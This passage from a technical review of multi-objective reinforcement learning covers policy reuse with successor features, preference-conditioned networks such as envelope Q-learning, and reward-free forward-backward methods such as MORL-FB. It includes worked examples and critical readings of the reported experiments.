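where Q is the expected utility from that point on. Without errors, the reasoning is short. If the agent takes one step by this rule and then sticks with the stored policy that looks best, it earns at least as much as any of them would have earned, since each policy's own next action was among the options. The same argument applies to the second step, the third and so on.

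The ε applies to every state, including those a stored policy would never reach by itself. In the corridor, the robot turns round only if it has a good estimate of what the second policy would do after item 1 is gone. That policy never collects item 1, so its own practice runs contain no such state. In an experiment with a robotic arm, Barreto and colleagues used every recorded step to update the successor features of all the stored policies, so each policy's successor features were also trained on some states that the others reach.

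A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible one. Suppose the stored policies are optimal for weights **w**₁, …, **w**ₙ, and let φ_max be the greatest length of the feature vector. Under new weights **w**, the loss is at most

(2 / (1 − γ)) · (φ_max · min over j of ‖**w** − **w**ⱼ‖ + ε).

Moving the weights from **w**ⱼ to **w** changes any policy's utility by at most φ_max‖**w** − **w**ⱼ‖ / (1 − γ). The stored policy may lose that much and the best policy for **w** may gain that much, which gives the factor of 2.

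The theorem supports the idea that an agent should do well on a preference close to one it has trained on, but its bound is very conservative. In the corridor with γ = 0.95, the weights (0.5, 0.5) are about 0.71 from either extreme, and the bound allows a loss of 28 even though the highest possible return is 1. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 for every weighting would take about 283 trained policies, although a single policy that collects both items is enough.

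Barreto and colleagues also suggest using the distance to save memory, by storing a new policy only if its weights are far enough from those already covered. This rule would sometimes store duplicates. In the four-policy example, the weights at p = 0.8 and p = 1 are about 0.28 apart, but A is the best policy for both. The weights at p = 0.35 and p = 0.38 are only 0.04 apart but have different best policies, though using the wrong one there does little harm.

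In practice, the method did far better than the bound suggests. In one experiment, an agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in four connected rooms, and the value of each kind of object changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, the agent's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which had roughly doubled the return of ordinary Q-learning. All the agents kept learning during each task, so the result reflects faster learning as well as better initial behaviour. The robotic arm experiment was a more direct test of unseen preferences. The arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions, and its performance on the other 8 also improved.

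Both theorems assume that only the reward changes. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) extend the second theorem to environments whose transition probabilities also change. One of the extra penalties in their guarantee depends on the stored task whose dynamics differ most from the new ones, because any stored policy can determine the next action. Adding a policy can therefore lower the guaranteed performance, which can't happen with shared dynamics and exact values. They trained an agent on four versions of a small grid with slippery floors and tested it on 620 combinations of slipperiness and step cost. Given the true weights for both, the agent chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for an agent with no representation of the dynamics.

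### Deciding which policies to store

Alegre and colleagues join the two methods, using Optimistic Linear Support to choose the training weights and generalised policy improvement to combine the stored policies for new weights. If the stored policies form a complete coverage set, the combined policy is optimal for every linear preference, but so is picking the best stored policy, because the set by definition contains an optimal policy for each preference. Combination helps most before the set is complete. If each policy in a partial set is optimal for its training weights, the combined policy's worst loss is no greater than the loss from picking the best stored policy or the distance bound above, whichever is smaller.

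The experiments compare this approach with training on random weights and with Worst Case Policy Iteration, which trains next on the weighting where the stored policies score lowest. On Deep Sea Treasure, three stored policies were enough for the combined policy to recover the entire coverage set. The worst-case method stopped improving once it had solved the weighting with the lowest optimal utility. A preference may score low because it is hard to satisfy, in which case further training on it achieves nothing, while other users may still lack a much better policy.

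In a four-room task, the worst-case method led for the first five policies, then stalled while the new method kept improving. In a task with a robotic arm and four targets, the new method solved the problem with five policies, while the alternatives had not solved it with 15. Choosing actions step by step also clearly beat picking the best stored policy in the arm task until the fifth policy was added. These comparisons count policies, each of which takes a training run, so they are weak evidence about total computing time.

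The optimistic ceiling can still send the agent to the wrong corner weight, because it measures what might be possible. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, by Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), ranks the corner weights by an improvement the agent can definitely achieve. This is the value of the combined policy minus that of the best stored policy, which in the corridor at p = 0.5 is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. If A and D can't be combined into anything better, the score at their crossing is zero, but the crossing stays on the list until the solver has finished with it, so a low score delays the discovery of B without preventing it.

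The 2023 method also adds policies to the set before they are fully trained. Alegre and colleagues prove that the set still improves steadily and becomes optimal in a finite number of steps if the solver is exact, or nearly optimal if the solver's error is bounded. They also bound how much any user can lose by relying on an unfinished set. To reduce the need for real experience, their second version learns a model of the environment and trains on simulated steps, giving priority to those where combining policies is expected to help most. They report better results than earlier methods on both discrete-action and continuous-action tasks.

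### How small can the set be?

Accepting a small loss can shrink the set considerably. If a robot's best return vectors form a quarter circle of radius 10 from (10, 0) to (0, 10), every weighting has its own best policy, so the exact coverage set is infinite. Yet three policies spaced evenly along the curve leave no user more than 7.6% below the optimum. Five reduce the worst loss to 1.9%, and nine to 0.5%. More policies are needed as objectives are added, because they have to cover a surface instead of an arc. Halving the spacing between policies takes roughly four times as many with three objectives and 32 times as many with six.

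These figures assume that the agent follows one stored policy throughout, and it may need fewer policies if it can combine them. In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) propose one policy per feature, each trained with a positive weight on its own feature and negative weights on the rest. In the corridor, one policy would fetch item 1 and avoid item 2, and the other would do the reverse. Combining them would let the agent collect both items for a user who wants both.

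This number grows only in proportion to the number of features, but according to Alegre and colleagues, the optimality guarantee holds only if rewards are undiscounted and each action has a predictable result. When they tried the approach with discounting in the four-room task, its three policies performed poorly on the test preferences.

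## How can one network act well for every preference?

A single neural network that receives the preference weights along with the state can replace a set of separately trained policies. However, all preferences share the network's parameters, so training it for one preference also changes its behaviour for the others, for better or worse.

### The preference as an input

Abels and colleagues built their conditioned network on deep Q-learning. The network takes the state s and the weights **w**, and outputs a vector **Q**(s, a, **w**) for each action a. The vector contains the predicted return on each objective if the agent takes action a and then follows the policy for **w**. The agent takes the action with the highest **w** · **Q**(s, a, **w**).

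To train the network, the agent takes a step, receives the reward vector **r** and reaches a new state s′. It then moves its estimate towards the target

**y** = **r** + γ**Q**(s′, a\*, **w**), where a\* is the action with the highest **w** · **Q**(s′, a′, **w**).

This is the scalarised update. Its target uses only the estimates for **w**, so it leaves out any better behaviour the agent has found while optimising for another preference.

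Abels and colleagues studied weights that change during learning, which makes forgetting a serious risk. They therefore trained on each recorded step twice, once under the current weights and once under a randomly chosen earlier weight vector. They tested this in Minecart, a simulated mining game in which the agent works from images and the value of each ore changes. With a large change every 50,000 steps, the network's average regret (the utility it lost compared with the optimal policy) was 0.253. Training on only the current weights raised regret to 0.347, which was worse than the 0.324 of a network that didn't receive the weights.

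The stored experience also tends to come from recent preferences. Abels and colleagues therefore kept a second store of complete episodes, chosen for their widely spread return vectors. This reduced regret from 0.253 to 0.180.

### Borrowing from other preferences

Envelope Q-learning, the method of Yang and colleagues, changes the target. It searches over actions and preferences together:

(T**Q**)(s, a, **w**) = **r**(s, a) + γ E[ **Q**(s′, a\*, **w**\*) ],

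where a\* and **w**\* are the pair that maximises **w** · **Q**(s′, a′, **w**′) over all actions a′ and all preferences **w**′. The user's own weights **w** still determine what each outcome is worth. The other preference **w**′ only selects which behaviour the agent would follow after the action.

Suppose the robot is learning for a user with p = 0.5 and reaches a state where it can turn left or right. It has discovered policy B, with returns of (8, 6), but only while training for p = 0.6. Its current estimates are below, along with each vector's value to this user.

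| Behaviour after the turn | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| As learned for p = 0.5 | (4, 7), worth 5.5 | (3, 5), worth 4.0 |
| As learned for p = 0.6 | (4, 7), worth 5.5 | (8, 6), worth 7.0 |

Suppose the step that brought the robot here had a reward of (0, −1), and γ is 0.9. The scalarised update uses only the first row and chooses left. Its target is (0, −1) + 0.9 · (4, 7) = (3.6, 5.3), which is worth 4.45 to the user. The envelope update uses both rows and chooses right, so its target is (7.2, 4.4), which is worth 5.8. When the robot later replays a right turn from this state, using both rows also raises the first row's estimate for right, and the robot begins to turn right for p = 0.5 as well. With the scalarised update, the robot would have to learn the rest of policy B again under p = 0.5.

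Generalised policy improvement uses the same kind of maximum, but takes it over stored policies when the agent chooses an action. Envelope Q-learning takes its maximum during training, so once a user supplies **w**, the agent only compares actions under **w**, which requires one pass through the network.

Borrowing can also spread mistakes. If (8, 6) were an overestimate, the envelope update would copy it into the estimates for p = 0.5. To make the estimates more accurate, Yang and colleagues use double Q-learning, which evaluates targets with a second network that is updated less often.

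### What the convergence proof covers

Yang and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised agent that updates every state, action and preference exactly. They measure the distance between two sets of estimates by the largest difference in utility:

d(**Q**, **Q**′) = max over s, a and **w** of | **w** · **Q**(s, a, **w**) − **w** · **Q**′(s, a, **w**) |.

This is a pseudo-metric, so two different sets of estimates can be at distance zero. At p = 4/11, policies B and D are both worth 6.73, so the predictions (8, 6) and (1, 10) are at distance zero there. The theorem therefore guarantees the right utility for every preference, but where policies tie, it doesn't determine which return vector the agent will deliver.

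The proof relies on T being a contraction, meaning that each update multiplies the distance between any two sets of estimates by at most γ. With γ = 0.95, a hundred updates would leave less than 0.6% of the initial error.

The contraction claim is slightly too strong. The distance d is computed by weighting each estimate only by the preference it was made for, but the envelope maximum also uses that estimate with other preferences. Suppose one set of estimates contains only zeros, and another is identical except that it predicts (1, 0) at p = 0. A user with p = 0 doesn't care about speed, so the distance between the two sets is zero. A user with p = 1 values (1, 0) at 1, so after one envelope update the distance is γ.

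The convergence result still holds despite this problem. Let U(s, a, **w**) be the highest value of **w** · **Q**(s, a, **w**′) over all **w**′. Each envelope update changes U exactly as an ordinary single-reward update for **w** would, so U approaches the best attainable utility at the usual rate. After the first update, **w** · **Q**(s, a, **w**) equals U.

If every update is exact and complete and both methods start from zero, the envelope and scalarised updates give identical utilities after every round, so the envelope update is no faster. Borrowing estimates from other preferences helps only when some estimates lag behind others, as happens when a neural network trains on samples.

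For neural networks, Yang and colleagues bound the final error at ε / (1 − γ), or 20ε when γ is 0.95, provided the trained network always stays within ε of the exact update. This condition has to hold for every state, action and preference, and nobody can check that for a large problem.

### Two losses and reused experience

Yang and colleagues train the network with two measures of error:

L_A = ‖**y** − **Q**(s, a, **w**)‖², L_B = | **w** · **y** − **w** · **Q**(s, a, **w**) |.

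L_A compares the predicted and target vectors, while L_B compares only their utilities. If the target is (8, 6) and p = 0.5, a prediction of (4, 10) has an L_B of zero, because both vectors have a utility of 7, but an L_A of 32. The error matters when the same estimate is used for another preference, such as p = 0.8, where the prediction has a utility of 5.2 and the target has a utility of 7.6.

L_A is hard to minimise because the best policy jumps from one solution to another as the weights change, which gives the loss many local minima. L_B has fewer, but it is too flat to guide training well, since many different vectors have the same utility. Yang and colleagues therefore minimise

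L = (1 − λ)L_A + λL_B

and gradually increase λ from 0 to 1. The network first learns realistic return vectors and then concentrates on utility. By the end, L_A has no weight, so nothing in the loss corrects a vector that drifts without changing the utility for its own preference.

The agent can also reuse its experience. A preference affects which action the agent chooses, but not what happens next. A step recorded while serving someone who wants speed is therefore equally valid training data for serving someone who wants to save energy, provided the agent stored the reward as a vector. Yang and colleagues pair each recorded step with many newly sampled preferences, adapting an idea from hindsight experience replay, which reuses an attempt at one goal as practice for others. In the restaurant task, this turned each batch of 64 recorded steps into 2,048 training examples.

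The sampled preferences also serve as the candidates **w**′ in the envelope maximum, because the agent can't search every possible preference. However, relabelling can't fill gaps in the agent's experience. If the submarine in Deep Sea Treasure has never reached the most distant treasure, reweighting its old journeys won't show what that treasure is worth.

### The 2019 experiments

Yang and colleagues compared the envelope network with a scalarised one based on the method of Abels and colleagues. Both replayed old steps under new preferences. On Deep Sea Treasure, with 2,000 training episodes, the two networks performed almost equally well. The envelope network had a coverage ratio of 0.994 and an adaptation error of 0.152, while the scalarised network had 0.989 and 0.165. The task has only ten treasures to find, which left little room for improvement.

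The fruit tree is a harder test because its size can vary. The agent chooses left or right at each branch until it reaches a fruit. Each network trained for 5,000 episodes, regardless of tree size. The table gives averages over five runs, with fruit counts calculated from the coverage ratios.

| Fruits on the tree | Found, scalarised | Found, envelope | Adaptation error, scalarised | Adaptation error, envelope |
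|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 32 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 64 | 54 | 62 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 128 | 66 | 85 | 0.077 | 0.027 |

The envelope network did better on both larger trees, but it still missed a third of the fruits on the largest. On the smallest tree, it found all 32 fruits in every run but fell about 1% short of the best utility. It must therefore sometimes have picked the wrong fruit for a user.

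In the restaurant task, Yang and colleagues ran 5,000 test dialogues. The envelope assistant succeeded in 89.5% of them and the scalarised assistant in 86.4%, and both averaged 8.1 turns. The envelope assistant's average utility was 2.65, against 2.38 for the scalarised assistant, a gap only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 0.22 in each score. An assistant trained for a single fixed preference, with a weight of 0.8 on brevity, averaged 2.53, higher than the scalarised assistant. Taking the preference as an input therefore doesn't guarantee a better result than training for one well-chosen compromise.

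The Super Mario agents had five objectives: moving forward, saving time, staying alive, collecting coins and eliminating enemies. They trained on one stage for 32,000 episodes, using an actor-critic method (one network chooses actions and another estimates their value). Over 500 test episodes with random preferences, average utility was 321 for the envelope agent and 163 for the scalarised agent, but the standard deviations were 147 and 78. The gap almost disappeared when all five objectives had equal weight (320 against 302), but was much wider when only coins and enemies counted (233 against 77).

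The test preferences came from the same roughly uniform distribution as the training preferences, so the experiments provide no evidence about regions of preferences that training left out.

Yang and colleagues' results also don't isolate the effect of the envelope maximum. In their pseudocode, the maximum covers only the preferences sampled for that update. When only one preference is sampled, the envelope maximum is the same as the scalarised maximum. Yet in that condition, the envelope network found about 55 of the 64 fruits, compared with 29 for the scalarised network. The gap must have another cause, most likely that the scalarised network predicts a single utility for each action, while the envelope network predicts all six returns.

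Abels and colleagues' network predicts vectors, and a version that predicted single utilities did worse. With the same rule for choosing training weights, average regret in Minecart was 0.288 for vectors and 0.338 for single utilities. The shared maximum probably helps too. As the number of sampled preferences rose from 1 to 32, the envelope network's error on the 64-fruit tree fell from 0.032 to 0.006, and the scalarised network's fell from 0.042 to 0.016. A cleaner test would change only the maximum and keep the vector outputs and losses the same.

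### What later methods change

A network can choose the best action by comparing every option in a video game with seven button combinations, but not for a robot that can apply any force to its joints. Later methods handle tasks like the robot's by training a second network to propose actions, and they change how preferences guide that training.

*PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022) addresses the problem of objectives with very different scales. In its example, energy efficiency runs from 0 to 1 and a latency score from 1 to 10. A user's weights **w** are 0.9 on efficiency and 0.1 on latency, and two actions have estimated returns of (0.9, 1) and (0.1, 10). The weighted sums are 0.91 and 1.09, so the agent picks the inefficient action. PD-MORL multiplies each weighted sum by the cosine similarity between **w** and the estimated returns, which is close to 1 when the two vectors point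 in nearly the same direction. The scores become about 0.68 and 0.13, and the agent picks the efficient action.

Many users would probably prefer that choice, but it no longer maximises the utility they stated. Dividing latency by 10 before applying the weights would also favour the efficient action, by 0.82 to 0.19, and would keep the utility linear. The cosine term assumes a person's weights point towards the returns they want, which often isn't true. Basaklar and colleagues partly correct for this by fitting an interpolator that maps preferences onto the solutions the agent can actually reach. They also divide the preference space among parallel workers so that every region gets explored.

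PD-MORL reportedly achieved up to 25% more hypervolume than earlier methods on simulated robots, with about a tenth as many parameters. But hypervolume doesn't measure whether the network runs the right policy for each user. The gain may also require more computation. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) found that PD-MORL needed more computing time than PG-MORL, which evolves a population of separate policies, but fewer steps in the environment. Giving both methods the same number of steps was impractical.

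Hung, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Q-Pensieve*, argue that sharing parameters does not by itself ensure that a policy improves for every preference. They therefore save copies of the value network during training. When the agent improves its policy for **w**, it uses the highest estimate from the current network or any saved copy, including estimates made for other preferences. If an update damages the current network's estimates for one user, the agent may still be able to use those of an earlier copy. The copies require no extra experience, and they found that storing just four improved performance significantly. They prove that the method converges for every preference, but the proof, like the one for envelope Q-learning, covers only finite problems with exact updates.

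Q-Pensieve also rewards some randomness, making the probability of each action proportional to exp(**w** · **Q** / α), where α is the temperature. If two actions are worth 7.0 and 6.9 and α is 0.1, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time. Its behaviour then changes smoothly as the weights pass the point where two actions are worth the same, but it sometimes takes a slightly worse action.

CAPQL, by Haoye Lu and colleagues (2023), addresses these crossings. Chen and colleagues credit it with showing that linear weights can reach every point on the Pareto front, because the achievable return vectors form a convex set when policies may act randomly. But for the robot at p = 4/11, B, D and every mixture of them are equally good, so nothing in training favors one over the others. CAPQL adds a strongly concave term to the reward, which gives each weighting a single best mixture and makes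 training more stable.

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* replaces the weights with a target return. The robot's user could ask for (4, 7) and in principle get policy C, which no linear weighting selects. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that this approach is designed for deterministic settings, where the same action always has the same result. It also requires the user to know which returns are achievable.

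Mu and colleagues keep envelope Q-learning but replace the given rewards with ones learned from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. They report that, on standard benchmarks, their agent matched one trained on the true rewards, and that it did better in energy management and highway driving. Since the final score depends on the true rewards, the better results suggest that the learned rewards were easier to train on. More recently, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported that also training on rewards outside the listed objectives gave better results than earlier single-network methods.

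### One network or a stored set?

Abels and colleagues compared their single conditioned network with a growing set of separate networks, each starting as a copy of the best one so far. When the weights in Minecart changed every 50,000 steps and both methods kept diverse episodes, the single network learned faster, but regret over the last 250,000 steps did not differ significantly (0.068 for the single network and 0.063 for the set). Without the diverse episodes, the single network's final regret was higher than the set's (0.184 compared with 0.139) because it was more prone to forgetting.

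When the weights moved steadily to a new target every ten episodes, final regret was 0.069 for the single network and 0.67 for the set, whose networks never had time to learn accurate values. This result is a poor guide to the two-phase design, because an agent that chooses its own training weights can stay with each one for as long as necessary. The comparison with infrequent changes is closer to that design, and there the two approaches did equally well by the end.

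Whether a single network saves memory depends on the problem. If each policy needs a large network to process images, storing 64 of them takes a lot of memory. But each of the 64 policies in the fruit tree problem is a path of six left-or-right choices, so all of them can be stored as 384 choices. The single network would have about 300,000 parameters, based on the layer sizes that Yang and colleagues list.

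The main weakness of a shared network is interference, where training for one preference worsens its behavior for others. Yang and colleagues saw small errors on the fruit tree task near weightings where the best policy changes. Errors there do little harm, but the network can also forget a policy altogether at any point in training, which is much more serious. Policies stored separately don't change when an operator adds a new one, so the operator doesn't need to test them again.

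A stored set is also easier to inspect. An operator can run A, B and D, record their returns and work out what every linear user will get. With a single network, the operator has to test many weightings. A grid in steps of 0.01 needs 101 tests with two objectives, and even a grid in steps of 0.1 needs 3,003 with six. The network's own predictions can't reliably replace these tests. On Deep Sea Treasure, Yang and colleagues scored the envelope network's behaviour at 0.998 out of 1 but its predicted utilities at only 0.850, whereas the scalarised network's predictions scored 0.950. Both networks behaved equally well, but an operator who relied on their predictions would have judged the envelope network worse.

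## Can an agent prepare before it knows the objectives?

Most of the agents described so far received a separate reward for each objective at every step of training and lacked only the weights. An agent can prepare with less information by exploring without any rewards and learning where its actions lead. Someone can then name both the objectives and the weights, which is the late binding that Azmani and colleagues propose. But the agent can't tell which parts of its surroundings will matter, so it may spend much of its time learning things that no user needs.

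### How much exploration is enough?

Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, calculated how much experience an agent needs if it explores without a preference. Their environment has S states, A actions, episodes of H steps, and d objectives that each pay between 0 and 1 per step. After exploring, the agent can collect no more data and has to compute a policy π_w for any preference **w** it receives. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every preference loses at most ε:

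V\*(**w**) − **w** · **V**(π_w) ≤ ε for all **w**.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs this many episodes:

min(d, S) · H³ · S · A / ε².

There are S · A state-action pairs, and the agent may have to try each one many times to estimate where it leads. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving ε takes four times as many episodes. The powers of H appear because longer episodes raise the highest possible return and give errors more steps to build up.

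The factor min(d, S) appears because the agent explores without knowing the preference, so the same data must serve every weighting. Extra objectives add more weightings for which the estimates could be wrong. The factor stops growing at S because by then the agent has learned the environment well enough for any reward. Wu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case every algorithm needs at least min(d, S) · H² · S · A / ε² episodes, so theirs can be improved by at most a factor of H, ignoring logarithmic factors.

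In full reward-free exploration, the agent must prepare for every possible reward function. The same algorithm then needs H³S²A / ε² episodes, which is 50 times as many with 100 states and two objectives. But Wu and colleagues note that the best algorithms for full reward-free exploration need fewer episodes by a factor of H. Compared with those, the advantage is S / (dH), which is only 2.5 in the same example if episodes last 20 steps, and it disappears once dH exceeds S.

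While exploring, the agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. It plans as if its only reward were a bonus that shrinks as the count grows, which sends it towards whatever it has tried least. At this stage it uses only the number of objectives, not their rewards, so in principle it could explore before anyone had named them. But the proof covers all weightings of a single list of objectives, and that list must be chosen independently of the data. If stakeholders look at the first results and then pick new objectives, it is safer to rely on the bound for full reward-free exploration.

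This agent has to solve a planning problem for each new preference, so it isn't strictly zero-shot. The bound is also useless for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously, because S is then infinite.

### Forward-backward representations

An agent can avoid planning for each new reward if it already knows how often each policy visits each state. Suppose a robot walks from position 0 of a corridor to position 3 and stays there, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Its discounted visits are 1 to position 0, 0.9 to position 1, 0.81 to position 2 and 7.29 to position 3. If someone later sets a penalty of 1 at position 1 and a reward of 2 at position 2, the robot can calculate that the policy is worth 2 × 0.81 − 0.9 = 0.72 without walking the corridor again.

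These discounted visits make up the successor measure. M^π(s, a, s′, a′) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a′ in state s′, if it starts with action a in state s and then follows π. For any reward R,

Q^π(s, a) = Σ M^π(s, a, s′, a′) R(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). Successor features add up features that somebody chose, whereas the successor measure counts visits to everything.

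The full table is far too large to store, since it needs an entry for every pair of state-action pairs under every policy. The forward-backward method of Touati and Ollivier approximates it with two neural networks:

M^π_z(s, a, s′, a′) ≈ **F**(s, a, **z**) · **B**(s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′).

Here ρ is the share of the training data that consists of the pair (s′, a′). The forward network **F** summarises where the agent will go, and the backward network **B** summarises how each place can be reached. The task vector **z** is a list of m numbers that selects one policy from the family. The agent trains both networks without rewards, using many task vectors. After each step, it adjusts the networks so that the visits predicted from the old state match the current visit plus γ times the visits predicted from the new state.

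Once someone specifies a reward, the agent computes its task vector by averaging over recorded state-action pairs, and then acts greedily:

**z**_R = E[ R(s, a) **B**(s, a) ],

π(s) = the action a that maximises **F**(s, a, **z**_R) · **z**_R.

The agent needs one such average for each objective. The task vector for a preference is then the weighted sum w₁**z**₁ + … + w_d**z**_d, so adapting to a new user takes almost no computation.

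If the factorisation is exact for every **z**, this policy is optimal for every bounded reward. In that case, **F**(s, a, **z**_R) · **z**_R equals the true value of the policy that **z**_R selects. That policy takes the best action according to its own values in every state, which makes it optimal in any Markov decision process.

Exactness is hard to achieve. In a finite environment, the successor measure of a single policy is an invertible matrix with one row for each state-action pair. Vectors of length m can reproduce it only if m is at least the number of pairs, which is 400 for 100 states and four actions. The simulated robots below have infinitely many states and task vectors of at most 1,000 numbers, so the guarantee never strictly applies to them. How much a user loses depends on the approximation error. For example, if **B** doesn't distinguish a hot motor from a cool one, no task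 vector can represent the goal of keeping the motor cool.

### Steering the training towards the objectives

Chen and colleagues tested the plain method on simulated robots and found that it did far worse than existing multi-objective methods. They suggest that it explores without regard to which states matter and trains on the wrong task vectors. It draws these vectors at random from a normal distribution. With two objectives, the task vectors for all preferences lie in a plane. If the vectors have m = 300 dimensions, a random one has on average only 2/300 of its squared length in that plane, so the agent spends most of its training on tasks that have little to do with the objectives.

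The paper's method, MORL-FB, draws a random preference and a random batch of recorded steps. It averages (**w** · **r**)**B** over the batch and rescales the result to a fixed length. The agent uses these vectors to explore and to train. Using the exact task vectors would keep the agent in the plane, where it could settle on bad behaviour while **F** and **B** are still poor. A batch gives a noisy estimate of the task vector, so the agent also practises tasks close to the ones users will set.

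MORL-FB also adds an auxiliary loss, the squared difference between the predicted utility and its target:

L_Q = ( **F**(s, a, **z**) · **z** − [ **w** · **r** + γ**F**(s′, π(s′), **z**) · **z** ] )².

This is the usual Q-learning error for the weighted reward. Plain forward-backward training can include a similar term, but it has no real reward, so it has to reconstruct a pseudo-reward from **B**.

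Both additions require the objectives' rewards during training. MORL-FB therefore uses reward-free learning to supplement its training on known objectives, and only its transfer tests include objectives absent from training.

On Ant, a four-legged robot with three objectives, the complete method averaged a utility of 3,930. Replacing the real rewards in the auxiliary loss with pseudo-rewards reduced this to 1,270, and removing the auxiliary loss reduced it to −1,530. Utility was 1,450 without guided task vectors and 1,370 without the forward-backward loss. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, guided task vectors made less difference, with a utility of 2,360 with them and 2,030 without.

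On a humanoid task with two objectives, removing the guidance cut utility from 813 to 238 but left hypervolume almost unchanged. The agent could evidently still produce good trade-offs, but it seems to have matched them to the wrong users, which hypervolume doesn't measure.

### How well MORL-FB performs

The main comparison covers six robot tasks with two to five objectives. Every method was trained for 3 million steps with five random seeds. In the table, GPI-LS is the 2023 method of Alegre and colleagues without its learned model.

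| Task | Objectives | MORL-FB | Best other method | Plain forward-backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 7,690 | 6,850 (Q-Pensieve) | 1,260 |
| Walker | 2 | 1,870 | 1,920 (GPI-LS) | 290 |
| Hopper | 3 | 2,360 | 1,820 (Q-Pensieve) | 10 |
| Ant | 3 | 3,430 | 1,810 (Q-Pensieve) | 10 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 813 | 451 (Q-Pensieve) | 244 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 1,110 | 720 (GPI-LS) | 550 |

MORL-FB had the highest average utility on five of the six tasks. In every task, it beat each competitor on at least 60% of 500 random preferences. Chen and colleagues also trained a separate specialist for each of 21 weightings on Walker. MORL-FB reached similar or better returns with 3 million steps, whereas the specialists needed 63 million combined. MORL-FB took 31 minutes per 100,000 steps, compared with 19 for PD-MORL and 216 for Q-Pensieve.

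The small differences are less reliable than the large ones. The default method's utility on Ant is 3,430 in this comparison, 3,930 in the component test and 3,770 in a test of loss weights. On Walker, Chen and colleagues report an average of 2,304 for the worst-served tenth of preferences, which is higher than the table's average of 1,870 for all preferences, so the two figures can't come from the same evaluation.

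The comparison also leaves out PD-MORL's interpolator, because training it takes three to five times as many samples. With the interpolator, PD-MORL did at least as well as MORL-FB for 60% of preferences on Ant and 56% on Walker. An operator who can easily generate samples in a simulator might accept the extra training.

Envelope Q-learning, an older method, remained slightly ahead of MORL-FB on small discrete tasks. Its utility on Deep Sea Treasure was 6.53, against 6.43 for MORL-FB and an optimum of 6.89. On the fruit tree task, it scored 5.07 against MORL-FB's 5.01, with an optimum of 5.08, and it matched or beat MORL-FB for 95% of preferences.

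### Few training preferences and new objectives

To test generalisation, Chen and colleagues retrained three methods on only the preferences that put all the weight on one objective and the one that weights all objectives equally, then tested them on the full range. The table gives average utility after training on all preferences and after training on only these few.

| Task | MORL-FB | Q-Pensieve | PD-MORL, no interpolator |
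|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 3 objectives | 2,360 → 2,260 | 1,820 → 1,720 | 1,290 → 1,050 |
| Ant, 3 objectives | 3,430 → 3,110 | 1,810 → 490 | 1,290 → 1,690 |
| Humanoid, 2 objectives | 813 → 819 | 451 → 451 | −5 → −4 |

MORL-FB kept at least 90% of its utility on every task when trained on four preferences for three-objective tasks and three preferences for two-objective tasks. This fits the design, since the task vector for an in-between preference is a mixture of vectors the agent has already trained on. But Chen and colleagues overstate the contrast when they describe a notable decline in both competitors, PD-MORL and Q-Pensieve, and minimal degradation in their own method. PD-MORL's utility rose on Ant, and Q-Pensieve's didn't change on Humanoid. MORL-FB's hypervolume on Ant fell by 24%, from 4.18 × 10¹¹ to 3.17 × 10¹¹.

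In another test, Chen and colleagues trained the agent on a Hopper task that rewarded forward speed and low control effort, then tested it with jump height as a third objective and upward speed as a fourth. MORL-FB scored a utility of 1,770 with three objectives and 1,590 with four, while the plain method scored 20 and 60. An agent trained on all three objectives scored 2,360, so the transferred agent reached 75% of that score without training for jump height.

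It's hard to tell how much of this comes from responding to the new objectives. A hopping robot leaves the ground whenever it moves forward, and the average utility still includes the two original objectives. A robot that ignored jump height could therefore score quite well. A more informative test would use preferences that are mostly about jump height, and compare the agent with a copy given only the weights for the original two objectives.

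### Choosing practice tasks without rewards

MORL-FB can pick relevant task vectors only if the objectives are known. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) pick them from recorded behaviour instead, so nobody has to supply a reward during training.

They start from the same problem with random task vectors. Let **ψ**^π be the discounted total of the m learned features that policy π collects, so that its return on task **z** is **ψ**^π · **z**. For task vectors drawn evenly in all directions with length 1, the variance of returns across policies averages

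(λ₁ + … + λ_m) / m,

where the λs are the variances of **ψ**^π along its main directions. If they add up to 1, the average is 0.02 with 50 features and 0.001 with 1,000. Most random tasks then give almost the same score to every behaviour the robot is capable of, and training noise hides the small differences that remain. Bendib and colleagues call this signal dilution.

To fix this, they cut random stretches from the recordings, add up the discounted features in each one, and rescale the total to length 1. The resulting vector defines the task on which that stretch scores highest, though another behaviour may score higher on the same task. They fit a smooth distribution to these vectors and draw the training tasks from it. In experiments with three simulated robots and several ways of learning features, performance on new tasks rose by 20% on average. With uniform sampling, performance on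 two of the robots had almost collapsed by 750 features, whereas the new method remained fairly stable up to 1,000. Adding uniformly sampled tasks back into the training set generally made the results worse.

A behaviour that is rare in the recordings will also be rare among the training tasks, even if a future user wants it. Each test used a single reward, such as one for walking, running or flipping, so the results don't show whether an agent trained this way can trade one objective against another. The method still needs scored examples once a task arrives. Bendib and colleagues computed the vector for each test task from the rewards of 5,120 random states.

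### Searching for the policy by trial

Azmani and colleagues leave the pretraining unchanged but search for the task vector instead of computing it with a formula. They collect states that the agent visited while exploring and use **B**(s) for each one as a candidate task vector. **B**(s) corresponds to a reward only for being in state s, so each candidate represents a visited state the agent could return to. In some runs they also add random vectors. For each of many weightings of the objectives, the agent tries the candidates, keeps the one with the highest weighted return, and runs it again to record its return vector. The return vectors that no other dominates form the estimated Pareto front.

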